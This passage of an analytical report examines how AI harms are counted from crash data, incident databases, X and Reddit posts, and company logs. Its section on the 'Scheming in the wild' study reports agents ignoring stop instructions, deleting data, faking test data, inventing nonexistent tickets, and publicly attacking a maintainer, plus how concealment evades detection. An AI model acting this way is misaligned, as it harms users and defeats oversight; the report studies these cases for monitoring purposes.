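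| City | Waymo crashes, June 2025 to April 2026 | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Crashes per million miles, using the 2026 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 5.7 |

Austin had the fewest crashes but appears to have the highest crash rate, perhaps largely because of how mileage was estimated. The estimate divides miles among the cities according to their shares of all the driverless miles Waymo had driven by the end of 2025, which gives too few miles to a city where the service is new and growing fast. Austin's share was about 6%, but it had about 11% of the miles driven in the first half of 2026, based on totals published by Waymo. With the 2026 split, Austin's rate falls to 5.7 and San Francisco's is the highest. The right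 split for the whole period is probably between the two, so it is unclear from these figures which city has the highest rate. Phoenix has the lowest rate with either split, although it had nearly twice as many crashes as Austin.

Even these rates depend partly on voluntary disclosure, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage anyway, so it was the only company Teoh and colleagues could compare with human drivers. They found that, per mile, its driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police.

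Most AI harms have no measure of use as good as mileage. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight face-swapping and similar tools on the code-sharing site GitHub as a substitute. Between February and September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most in any period they examined, but the rate adjusted for the tools' popularity was close to its long-run average because that popularity had also grown. The researchers could not tell whether each use had become less likely to cause harm or whether the popularity measure had just grown faster than the number of recorded incidents.

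### Reading trends from news-based counts

The state received collision reports throughout the period, so a month with no driverless-car incidents in the database is not evidence that no collisions happened. The 75 incidents generated 565 news reports, more than seven each, so journalists are not ignoring driverless cars. They reasonably focus on the crashes that interest readers most, and the number of those crashes can change while the total stays the same.

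News-based records can still influence how people see a trend. In early 2026, Atherton called deepfake fraud "a default business model" in an AI Incident Database blog post. Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues use the episode to argue that experts should interpret the database before anyone makes claims about trends.

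The researchers tried this for driverless cars. By reading individual reports, they identified three main turning points: Waymo's first recorded California incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in the database in 2022, and its departure after the 2023 crash. This is a sensible use of the database, because a detailed account of one crash can reveal things that a monthly total cannot. But it is a weak test, because the researchers already knew the industry's history and had seen the state's data. Their success does not show that a panel without that knowledge could have spotted the changes as they happened.

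The study also did not look at social media, so it cannot show whether posts on X or Reddit would track collisions any better than news does. A researcher could test this with the state's files by taking a sample of reported collisions, searching for posts from the same place and day, and counting how many of the collisions those posts mentioned. The DMV also accepts reports from the public through its *Report an Autonomous Vehicle Incident or Safety Concern* page, so the researcher could check how many people who posted about a collision had reported it there.

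## AI agents that act against instructions: evidence from posts on X

An AI agent is a system that can act on a user's behalf, for example by editing files, running commands or sending email. Agent failures usually happen on a user's own computer, where police and journalists won't see them, but the user may well post a screenshot. This makes X a more natural place to look for agent failures than for car crashes.

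In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for posts about AI systems that disobeyed or misled their users. The three work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and the UK government's AI Security Institute funded the project. They counted 698 distinct incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, with almost five times as many in the last month as in the first. The best-documented cases are convincing, but the increase is much harder to interpret.

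### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The researchers define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the user or developer wants. A single post is rarely enough to prove both the covertness and the misaligned goal, so they also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which requires only one of the two. An agent that openly ignores an instruction can therefore qualify.

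The collection included only posts that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm (such as "exfiltrate" or "yikes"), and contained either an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. An image or link lets readers see what the system produced instead of relying on the user's description, but requiring one excluded posts that described a problem only in words.

| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage |
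|---|---|---|
| Posts matching the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 | 0.5% |
| Distinct incidents | 698 | |

A cheap language model screened the posts and was instructed to keep anything borderline. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model made by Anthropic, then read the text and images of the remaining posts and scored each from 0 to 9 on the strength of its evidence. A post gets a 3 if the behaviour could easily be an ordinary error. It gets a 5 if a transcript or screenshot makes an ordinary error the less likely explanation, even if the evidence is partial or the behaviour minor. A 9 requires unmistakable evidence of behaviour that is serious, strategic and covert. Claude was instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt and to mark down jokes, advertisements and cases in which the user had deliberately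 provoked the behaviour.

No incident scored 9. One scored 8, 29 scored 7, 152 scored 6, and the other 516 scored 5. Raising the threshold by one point would have cut the total from 698 to 182.

Several people often post about the same event, so the researchers removed duplicates. Software grouped posts whose summaries used similar wording, then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days if their wording was at least loosely similar. The researchers reviewed every group of three or more posts and list Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for this step. One event accounted for 112 of the 895 posts.

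Some duplicates remained. Five posts about Replit, a coding service, count as five incidents, although one rounds up several products' failures and two are later reports of events already on the list. The earliest post describes the deletion of a database with records on more than 1,200 executives. This appears to be a case that Fortune magazine reported in July 2025, three months before the study period began, so a post can come well after the event it describes.

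Errors like these probably have little effect on the total. The software had 809 groups before it began merging them by product and action. Even if all of those merges were mistakes, the true total would be about 16% higher.

### How far to trust the scores

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts on the same scale. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.70. The researchers then ran each of nine language models on the posts three times. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the experts' consensus, which was usually the mean of their two scores, with an average kappa of 0.77.

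The model did about as well as another expert would have, which is a good result. It seems to outperform the experts only because it was compared with their average, which is steadier than either expert alone. If two experts agree with each other at 0.70, a third expert of the same quality should agree with their average at about 0.76.

A more serious problem is that the researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour they were looking for, rather than at random. Among all the screened posts, fewer than 1 in 200 scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly passed just 0.25% of the screened posts, about 460 of the 895 would be false alarms. A check on 52 posts cannot rule this out, because even if all 52 had been irrelevant and the model had rejected every one, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the false-alarm rate at about 6%.

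The weighted kappa also gives little weight to a disagreement between 4 and 5, although that difference determines whether a post is counted, and about three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5. Precision is therefore unknown, but experts could estimate it by reading a random 200 of the 895 posts. Recall would be harder to estimate, because any missed cases are scattered among 3.2 million posts that the screening model discarded. If experts read 300 of those and found nothing, the discarded posts could still contain as many as 32,000 relevant ones.

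False alarms are a bigger problem for the total than for the trend. Suppose the model wrongly passed 0.1% of screened posts each month. About 31 of the 65 incidents in the first month would be false, but only about 53 of the 319 in the last. The real increase would then be nearly eightfold instead of fivefold. False alarms could have produced the rise only if the model wrongly passed a much larger share of posts in later months.

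### What the posts described

In February 2026 an agent called OpenClaw started clearing out the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, and continued after she repeatedly told it to stop. In this event, which had 112 posts, the agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails and later acknowledged that it had violated her instructions, according to Shaffer Shane and colleagues. The AI Incident Database entry is more cautious, with the wording that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete them.

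The only incident to score 8 involved matplotlib, a popular software library for drawing charts. An agent submitted a change to the code, and when a maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". The maintainer wrote his own account, and the agent's owner released its instructions, which contained no explicit request for such a post. Few of the other incidents have evidence from both sides.

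Many of the others involved lost data. One coding agent deleted a company's live systems, including two and a half years of students' submitted work. A user asked another agent to clear a cache, and it erased an entire drive containing years of photographs. In other cases, systems reported work they had not done. One coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault in a dashboard, then generated fake data that made the repair appear to work. Grok, the chatbot built into X, told a user over several months about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist.

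Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse, often because the user had a backup. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also say that the more severe cases are hard to attribute to scheming. The agent that erased the drive may have misunderstood what the user meant by the cache.

The posts are much stronger evidence of what a system did than of why it did it. A user can check whether files were deleted, for example, but can't check a motive in the same way. In several of the published examples, the system gave a motive after the user confronted it, such as when it said it had invented test results "to sound authoritative". A language model can produce a fluent explanation like this whether or not it is true. The researchers similarly warn that chains of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, do not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

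Screenshots are also easy to fake. The researchers consider links to shared conversations more reliable because users cannot edit them. But these links come from chatbots, and agents often work outside the chat window, so shared links are the evidence least likely to document incidents such as a deleted database.

Outside commentators have questioned whether an agent's motive matters. Scientific American, discussing recent agent incidents, points out that agents "need no independent agenda to cause damage" if they have a broad goal and access to real systems. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told the magazine that the behaviour has roots in an older machine-learning problem.

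This is a reason for monitors to record such cases before their cause is known. Drug regulators accept reports on suspicion for the same reason, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data to the UK's Yellow Card scheme. It is also a reason not to call all 698 cases "scheming", since most of them show at best that something went wrong in a way that looked like disobedience or concealment.

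### Why the count rose

The researchers compared incidents with two measures of how much people posted about AI. The first and last months in the table each cover 32 days.

| | 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 9 February to 12 March 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Posts that passed screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
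| Distinct incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |

The rise from 2 incidents a day to 10 is too large to be chance, but a change in how AI systems behave is only one of at least four possible causes. Common Dreams, a US news site, reported the rise as chatbots "scheming" against users nearly five times as often as in October.

Part of the increase is explained by more people talking about AI. In a regression over the whole period, incidents grew by about 47% a month, or about 27% after adjusting for the daily numbers of screened posts and negative posts. Over the four months between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last, incidents would rise nearly fivefold at the unadjusted rate and about 2.6-fold at the adjusted rate.

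However, the adjustment does not account for the attention that individual incidents attract. The email, matplotlib and student-data cases all happened in the final month. Removing duplicates keeps the email case from being counted 112 times, but it does not remove a separate incident that another user posted only because he had read about Yue's. This would be stimulated reporting, and one way to look for it would be to compare daily counts just before and just after the email story spread.

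People may also have posted better evidence. The rate of incidents per screened post almost tripled, from 0.21% to 0.60%. If users had become three times as likely to attach a clear log instead of a vague complaint, the scoring model would have produced the same increase with no change in the number of failures. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but neither of their two comparison measures addresses it, because neither accounts for the quality of the evidence.

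Growth in the use of agents probably explains much of the rise. OpenClaw was released in November 2025, so almost nobody could have posted about it in the first month of the study. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released more capable models during the study period. One expert quoted by Common Dreams blamed "hyperbolic marketing" for pushing people towards riskier uses. If the use of agents grew fivefold over these months, a constant rate of failure per task would produce the whole rise. Checking this requires a count of agent sessions. The number of negative posts about AI is a poor substitute because it includes complaints about chatbots and AI-generated pictures.

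The remaining explanation is that newer systems were more likely to disobey in the same circumstances. The researchers say their method cannot reliably track such a change. A laboratory could give the same tasks to the October and March models, although a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Developers could calculate failures per session from their own logs, which would separate changes in use from changes in behaviour much more directly.

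### The count fell and then rose again

The centre has continued the search as the Loss of Control Observatory. The observatory had recorded 1,664 incidents by 9 August, according to a Chinese news report on its August findings, Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | Incidents | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| March peak | | 10.5 |
| June | 158 | 5.3 |
| July | 306 | 9.9 |
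| 30 days to 7 August | 338 | 11.3 |

The news coverage focused on the increase from June to July. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) correctly reported that the number had almost doubled. But the July average was slightly below the March peak, and the record 30 days were only 8% above that peak. The figures look more like a large dip followed by a recovery than continued rapid growth.

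People probably did not use agents half as much in June as in March, so the dip likely has other causes. Attention may have faded after the winter's viral stories, developers may have fixed some common failures, or the observatory's collection may have changed. Unless the fixes account for most of the dip, it is evidence that the monthly count is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave.

The observatory warns that the popularity of AI tools and users' willingness to post both affect its figures, according to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026). Publicity may also have contributed to the summer rise. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) mentions recent reports of hundreds of agents collaborating to hack a software repository, and users who had read such reports might take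 more notice of odd behaviour by their own agents.

The same article reports that a growing proportion of incidents involved more serious deception or misalignment, although most caused no significant harm. More posting alone would not change the proportion, but publicity can also change which incidents people think are worth posting, so the increase is weaker evidence than it seems.

### How many reached the AI Incident Database

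Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that the AI Incident Database captured "only a small fraction" of the incidents they found, but do not say how many. Without that number, nobody can calculate an under-reporting rate, though the database's own summaries allow a rough check.

Between February and April 2026 the database added 109 entries, of which Atherton classed seven as failures of agents or similar software. Five of the seven date from the study period, and four of those match cases that Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe: the matplotlib blog post, the lost student work, the erased drive, and an outage at Amazon's cloud business. The fifth, in which an agent allegedly deleted 15 years of family photographs, is not among their published examples. The email case appeared in the next batch, which Atherton dates to May to July, so it took more than two months to enter the database.

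That makes at least five matches, or 0.7% of the 698. There may be more, because the database may have added matching cases before February or after July, or classed them under other headings. Even several times as many would be a small fraction, so the researchers' description is almost certainly right.

Many of the 698 would fall outside the database's definition of an incident, so it would be wrong to conclude that the database misses 99% of such harms. For example, an agent that falsely claims to have saved a file does little damage if the user notices at once. Claude Opus 4.6 rated each post for harm as well as for evidence, so researchers could make a fairer comparison by searching the database for each incident with at least moderate harm.

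The overlap also shows how badly capture-recapture can fail here. The study describes five of the six agent failures identified above from the period it covers. If the study and the database were independent lists, the estimated total would be 698 × 6 / 5, or about 840 incidents, and the X search would have found 83% of them. That share is implausibly high. The lists are far from independent, because posts about a dramatic failure attract journalists, whose articles bring the case into the database.

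News-based collections handle large batches of small incidents especially badly. The OECD monitor has one entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), for the entire study of nearly 700 cases. It has another, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), for the more than 300 incidents in July, so anyone counting entries would count only two incidents.

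The AI Incident Database can still be the better source for a particular case. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe the Amazon outage as a 13-hour failure of the company's cloud infrastructure. The failure recorded in the database was much smaller. It affected Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in mainland China.

### Failures that nobody posts

Most of the people who posted the 2026 incidents were software developers using AI at work, according to Eastern Eye. They are good witnesses, since they know what the agent was supposed to do and often have a log of what it did. But their posts are little evidence about agents in hospitals, schools or government offices. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched only X, where technology professionals are over-represented, and they expect Reddit and the code-sharing site GitHub to contain many more cases. Developers may also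 be unable to post about the worst failures, because a screenshot could expose an employer's confidential code or customer data.

An agent can harm people other than its user. Eastern Eye describes an Australian whose OpenClaw agent removed another gym member from the waiting list for a popular class so that its user could have the place. When the user found out, the agent apologised but could not restore the other member's position. If the user had kept quiet, that member would have had no reason to suspect AI was involved.

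Users can post about an agent's false claim only after discovering that it is false, so the search misses agents that hide their actions well. If future systems became better at concealment, the number of posts could fall while the problem grew. A falling count would therefore be poor evidence of safety, particularly for the covert behaviour that the researchers most want to detect.

The 698 incidents also cannot show whether disobedience is common or extremely rare, because there is no denominator. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number is almost certainly higher than their count, but say only developers' internal monitoring data could show how much higher.

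The data could still support the kind of comparison that drug regulators make without a denominator. The scoring model recorded the product, behaviour and level of harm for each post, so the incidents are all classified in the same way. Researchers could fill in the four-cell table and check, for instance, whether deleted data makes up a larger share of incidents for one coding agent than for the others. But 698 incidents spread across 20 or so companies and products would leave many cells nearly empty. The 1,664 incidents recorded by August would help, provided the observatory classified them all in the same way.

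## Everyday AI harms described on Reddit

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for AI harms of every kind on Reddit, whereas Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for one kind of failure on X. The Reddit team, most of whom work at Google, used Google's language model Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite to go through 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model picked out about 575,000 posts about AI harms and sorted them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The computing cost $3,515.

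The result is a detailed picture of what bothers Reddit users about AI. Rowe and colleagues also claim that this kind of monitoring shortens the detection of harms from months to days, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

### From posts to categories

Reddit is divided into forums by topic. To choose forums, Rowe and colleagues ran the model on a sample of posts from every active forum in May and June 2026, then kept the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harms. They collected posts from those forums for the full 18 months, leaving out posts shorter than 50 words. They also left out all comments, because their copy of Reddit contained only some of the comments.

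Rowe and colleagues built their list of AI risks from the posts, whereas experts usually write the list first and then fit cases into it. The model summarised each post in two or three sentences and extracted short concepts from the summary, such as "API token leaks" or "sycophancy and excessive agreement". This produced 1.6 million concepts, many of them the same idea in different words, which the model merged in batches until 43,000 remained. The researchers ranked these by the number of posts they came from and used the model to arrange the top 20,000 into categories and subcategories. The model then assigned each post to every category that fitted.

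Two researchers compared the Reddit categories with the 24 entries in the expert taxonomy of MIT's AI Risk Repository. The categories fully covered 13 entries, partly covered 8 and did not cover 3: concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. Some posts discussed these subjects, but too few to form a category. More than 70% of the posts concerned harm to the person writing, and few people could identify a specific occasion when the concentration of power in the AI industry harmed them.

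However, "covered" means only that the Reddit list has a matching heading. Posts may still reveal few of the actual cases.

News-based collections, by contrast, tend to record harm to people other than the AI system's user. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) found such harm in most of the 499 publicly reported incidents it analysed. A user who gets bad tax advice from a chatbot is unlikely to make the news but may well complain on Reddit.

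### What the posts added

The Reddit subcategories are often more specific than MIT's entries, and they include complaints that a product team could act on. Delivery drivers complain about pay algorithms they can't predict. Office workers describe managers who order them to use AI tools and leave them to correct the output. Other people report that an update switched their apps back to sharing their data.

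Many of the posts counted as harms describe fears rather than events, because the researchers included worries if the writer was clearly distressed. One person had used a chatbot as a therapist, then deleted the account and was terrified that the conversations would leak. The researchers classified this post as exposure of personal information, although it mentions no leak. About half of the 82,024 posts in the psychological harm category express anxiety about AI in general, such as the fear of losing a career to it. Although the distress is real, the total of 575,000 posts is not a count of harmful events.

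People who post about a harm can also be wrong about its cause. One job applicant recorded answers to interview questions, received a rejection within five minutes and concluded that an AI must have judged their expressions and intonation. The applicant may be right, but a simple rule about qualifications could have triggered the rejection just as fast.

### Grief for a withdrawn model

The most distinctive addition is grief after a company withdraws or changes a chatbot that people use as a companion. Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent in any expert taxonomy they reviewed. They assigned 8,477 posts to this subcategory, about 1.5% of the total. The largest spikes were in August 2025 and February 2026.

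Both spikes concerned GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed most users' access to the older model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that thousands of people protested within hours and that OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026).

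Researchers had already studied this kind of grief, though the lists of risks did not include it. Lai cites earlier studies of people who mourned after the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023 and after another app, Soulmate, closed.

It is hard to say how many people were affected. The 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o that Wu (2026) collected for *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* came from only 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten posts each. About 11% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about the campaign itself, such as petitions. In Lai's smaller sample, from the first nine days of the protest, 381 accounts wrote 1,482 posts. About 27% of those posts expressed emotional attachment, and 13% described relying on the model for practical tasks. Rowe and colleagues report the number of posts in each subcategory but not the number of authors,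 so their 8,477 posts may also come from far fewer people.

On the other hand, most people who lost the model probably posted nothing. If OpenAI's 0.1% refers to the roughly 850 million people who used ChatGPT each week, about 850,000 were still choosing GPT-4o on a given day. Wu's 6,270 accounts would be less than 1% of them, and nobody knows how many of the others minded losing it.

Users complained that the newer models were "cold" and "robotic". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of the models, rejects in its title the explanation that they had lost empathy. As with the thyroid tablets, people may be right that a product has changed and that they feel worse, but wrong about what changed.

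According to Wu, OpenAI presented a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements. The posts show what people who were attached to GPT-4o lost in the change, but they can't show how many others it protected, because nobody posts about a dependency they never developed. A company that responded to such posts by simply trying to minimise complaints might keep a harmful model running.

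Longer notice is easier to justify. GPT-4o's users had 15 days' notice of its retirement. In May 2026, OpenAI gave users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' for o3 in its *Model Release Notes*. The protests may have contributed to the longer notice, but OpenAI does not give a reason.

### How quickly could anyone have known?

Rowe and colleagues cite the spikes as evidence that their method can detect a harm within days. The posts did appear within days, but the researchers ran their analysis in August 2026, a year after the first spike. They also built the categories from a collection that included the posts about GPT-4o. An analyst in early August 2025 might not have had a grief subcategory that would show the spike.

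These harms were also unusually easy to detect, because OpenAI chose the date of each change and could see the reaction without any special software. Wu found that posts on X rose rapidly once OpenAI announced the February retirement, about two weeks in advance. A drug regulator isn't told in advance which side effect will appear, or when.

Two events in the same 18 months would make better tests. Wu describes an April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew because it made GPT-4o excessively flattering. In late September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, regardless of which model the user had selected. Users may have noticed either problem before the company acknowledged it. To find out, researchers could build categories from earlier posts only, look for an unusual rise before each acknowledgment, and count how many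 rises in other subcategories would have been false alarms.

Reddit posts about AI agents acting without permission rose steeply in early 2026, as did similar posts on X, but the rise followed the launch of well-publicised products such as OpenClaw.

The overall rise in posts about AI harms is even harder to interpret. Rowe and colleagues think it reflects wider use of AI and a proportional rise in harms. But their choice of forums would produce some of the rise by itself, because they picked the forums that had the most complaints at the very end of the period. A forum that was full of complaints in early 2025 but quiet by May 2026 was unlikely to be picked. Reddit was also growing, with daily users up 19% in a year to 116 million, according to The Desk's *Reddit stock pops after bright Q3 earnings report* (2025).

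### How many posts the filter missed

To test the filter, two researchers read 50 posts the model had flagged and 50 it had not. They report a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.97. The first two columns below show the counts these figures imply, and the last two show those counts scaled up to the whole collection.

| | Sample: about AI harm | Sample: not about AI harm | All posts: about AI harm | All posts: not about AI harm |
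|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 15 | 402,500 | 172,500 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 49 | 102,500 | 5,022,500 |

In the sample, the filter found 35 of the 36 relevant posts, or 97%. But half of the sample was flagged posts, whereas the model flagged only about a tenth of the collection. Each unflagged post in the sample represents 102,500 posts in the collection, so the one relevant post the filter missed represents 102,500 missed posts. Recall for the whole collection is therefore about 402,500 / 505,000, or 0.80.

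This calculation assumes that the model classified all 5.7 million posts. The paper's breakdown of computing costs supports this, since it lists 5,754,505 classifications.

One missed post is a very weak basis for any estimate. The 95% confidence interval for 1 in 50 runs from about 0.05% to 10.7%, so the filter could have missed anywhere from 2,600 to 546,000 posts. Even if the precision is exactly right, recall could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.99. If the sample had contained no missed posts, the researchers would have calculated perfect recall, an error Webber (2012) warns about in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*. If they read 2,000 unflagged posts and 2% were relevant, the range for recall would narrow to about 0.74 to 0.85.

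Even a recall of 0.80 would apply only to posts of at least 50 words in the chosen forums. Nobody has measured the share of AI harms that reach Reddit, and recall is not an estimate of it.

Rowe and colleagues deliberately used a loose filter and relied on the sorting stage to remove false alarms. But only 21,629 posts ended up under "Other". Even if all of those were false alarms, about 150,000 more false alarms would remain in the named categories.

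The check on the sorting stage could easily have missed complaints that didn't involve AI. The researchers read 60 posts and judged that 89% of the model's labels fitted, but a label such as "software bugs" fits a complaint about a crashing app whether or not the app uses AI.

People also find it difficult to decide what a complaint is about. The two researchers initially agreed on 72% of these labels, with a kappa of only 0.31, although kappa tends to be low when almost every label in a sample is correct. In *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), a study of 17,012 app reviews, human coders agreed closely on the sentiment of a review (kappa = 0.89) but much less on its theme (0.54).

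### Common complaints and rare harms

User frustration was by far the largest category, with 45% of posts. This is how some of the subcategories compare. A post can appear in more than one.

| Subcategory | Posts | Share of all flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Minor annoyances | 99,458 | 17.3% |
| Anxiety about AI | 40,959 | 7.1% |
| Exposure of personal information | 36,045 | 6.3% |
| Deepfakes and other synthetic media | 14,929 | 2.6% |
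| Agents acting without permission | 8,933 | 1.6% |
| Grief over a companion | 8,477 | 1.5% |
| Severe mental-health crises and self-harm | 5,393 | 0.9% |

Posts about minor annoyances outnumber those about severe mental-health crises by about 18 to 1. If the model wrongly added 1% of all non-crisis posts to the crisis subcategory, the misclassified posts would outnumber those now in it.

A new harm is even harder to see because it has no subcategory yet. Suppose a fault in a smart-home device injures people and 20 of them post about it in one month. The model would probably classify their posts under malfunctions of smart devices and robots, which receives about 1,290 posts a month. That number would typically vary by about 36 through chance alone, so nobody would notice 20 more. Twenty posts would stand out in a subcategory of their own that was normally empty, but Rowe and colleagues built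 the subcategories from the 20,000 most common concepts, and a rare new harm would probably be among the 23,000 they left out.

Studies of app reviews can also miss rare harms. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025) covers more than a million reviews of 171 apps and identifies the ten most common topics. A harm mentioned in 1 of every 10,000 reviews would come up about 100 times, too few to make that list. Much of what people write about even romance with AI is mundane. In *Technically Love* (2026), a study of 3,292 Reddit posts on the subject, 31% of the posts were about technical problems, 26% were about platforms' rules, and 17% were about users' behaviour and its personal consequences.

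Searching for one serious harm works better than listing common topics. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) started with 154,315 reviews of Replika and narrowed them to 35,105 negative reviews of moderate length. A language model flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot, and the researchers read every flagged review and confirmed 800. These make up about 0.5% of the original reviews, so a list of common topics could easily miss them. However, journalists had already reported the problem, so the researchers knew what to look for.

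An analyst looking for unknown harms in the Reddit data could start with the posts under "Other" and the 23,000 discarded concepts. The model also labelled how severe each writer seemed to consider the harm, so the analyst could first read the posts labelled most severe. The researchers checked this label on only eight posts, and it was correct for all eight.

The four-cell comparison is possible here too, because all 575,000 posts have labels from the same list. The labels do not include the product, but many forums cover a single chatbot. An analyst could therefore check whether severe crises make up an unusually large share of posts in one chatbot's forum, though a large share might only reflect that forum's culture or rules.

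### Whom Reddit leaves out

A quarter of US adults use Reddit, according to a 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center. The share is 40% among people under 30 but 6% among those 65 or over. It is 36% among college graduates but 12% among people who did not go beyond high school. Men (27%) and women (23%) differ much less, though these figures cover all users, and the people who post may be less evenly split between men and women.

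These gaps affect which harms appear. An 80-year-old who loses her savings to a scammer with a cloned voice is unlikely to describe it on Reddit, though a grandchild might. Americans are also heavily over-represented, making up about 44% of Reddit's daily users according to The Desk. Rowe and colleagues did not systematically test how well the model handled other languages.

News-based records may not fill these gaps. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from three public collections, and none includes a child's own account. It also warns that such collections under-count harms that build up slowly, such as dependency, because there is rarely a single event to report.

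Reddit posts can help reveal harms that develop slowly, at least among people who use the site. *Frictionless Love* (2026) examines 248,830 posts from seven forums about AI companions for signs of behavioural addiction. Posts about companions acting as a coach or guardian mentioned disrupted daily lives and damaged offline relationships more often, even though these companions also brought practical benefits. The signs come from the text alone, so they are not diagnoses, and people with a problem may be more likely to post.

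Rowe and colleagues designed their software to work on other text too, such as app reviews and customer-support messages. These would include reports from some people who never use Reddit, but only those who know they are dealing with AI and think it worth complaining.

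## Chatbots and mental-health crises: posts, complaints and company logs

People who are losing touch with reality are unlikely to complain about a chatbot that agrees with them. Many of the first public accounts of chatbot-linked delusions came from relatives, who wrote on Reddit in the spring of 2025 that ChatGPT had convinced someone close to them of a divine mission. Press investigations, lawsuits and medical case reports followed. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated from users' conversations that about 0.07% of its weekly users, more than half a million people, showed possible signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions) or mania (a state of extreme energy that can bring grandiose beliefs).

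The gap between that estimate and the handful of formal complaints can't be treated as the share of harms that go unreported, because a sign of psychosis in a conversation does not mean that the chatbot caused it. Researchers still disagree about how often chatbots cause psychosis.

### How the accounts became public

In 2023, before the posts appeared, the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard suggested that realistic conversations with AI could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review. That year a London court heard that a chatbot had encouraged a man who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, planning to kill the Queen. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 569*. In 2024 a mother sued Character.AI, which makes AI companions, over her son's death. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* describes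 this as the first federal case to allege that a chatbot caused a user's death.

Accounts of delusions began to accumulate in spring 2025. In March a mother in Utah complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that ChatGPT was advising her delusional son not to take his medication. In April OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations. A screenwriter who had used it almost daily for a year and a half told CBS News that "a huge amount of us" began to spiral because of that change, referring to herself and others she had met with similar experiences. Later in April OpenAI released an update that made the chatbot flatter its users, then quickly withdrew it.

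By May, Rolling Stone had reported on Reddit users whose partners and friends believed that they had sacred missions, a story Tangermann relayed for the news site Futurism in *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions*. In June, Futurism published its own investigation, *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions* (2025), and The New York Times published a long article on the subject. In August, the press described a Canadian man whose conversations with ChatGPT had convinced him that the fate of the world was in his hands, a case covered in OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025). By then such accounts were going viral under the label "AI psychosis", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

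The news-based collections picked up the story fairly quickly after the press reported it. An OECD monitor entry dated 20 May, *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns* (2025), draws on the Reddit testimonies and the Rolling Stone article. The AI Incident Database took a little longer. Atherton's list of its additions for April and May 2025 includes three entries in which chatbots allegedly encouraged or failed to discourage suicide, but none about delusions. The database's first entry explicitly about delusions appears to be *Incident 1106*, which Atherton lists among the additions for June and July.

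| Where accounts of chatbot-linked delusions appeared | Date of an early example |
|---|---|
| Complaint to the FTC | March 2025, but public only that summer |
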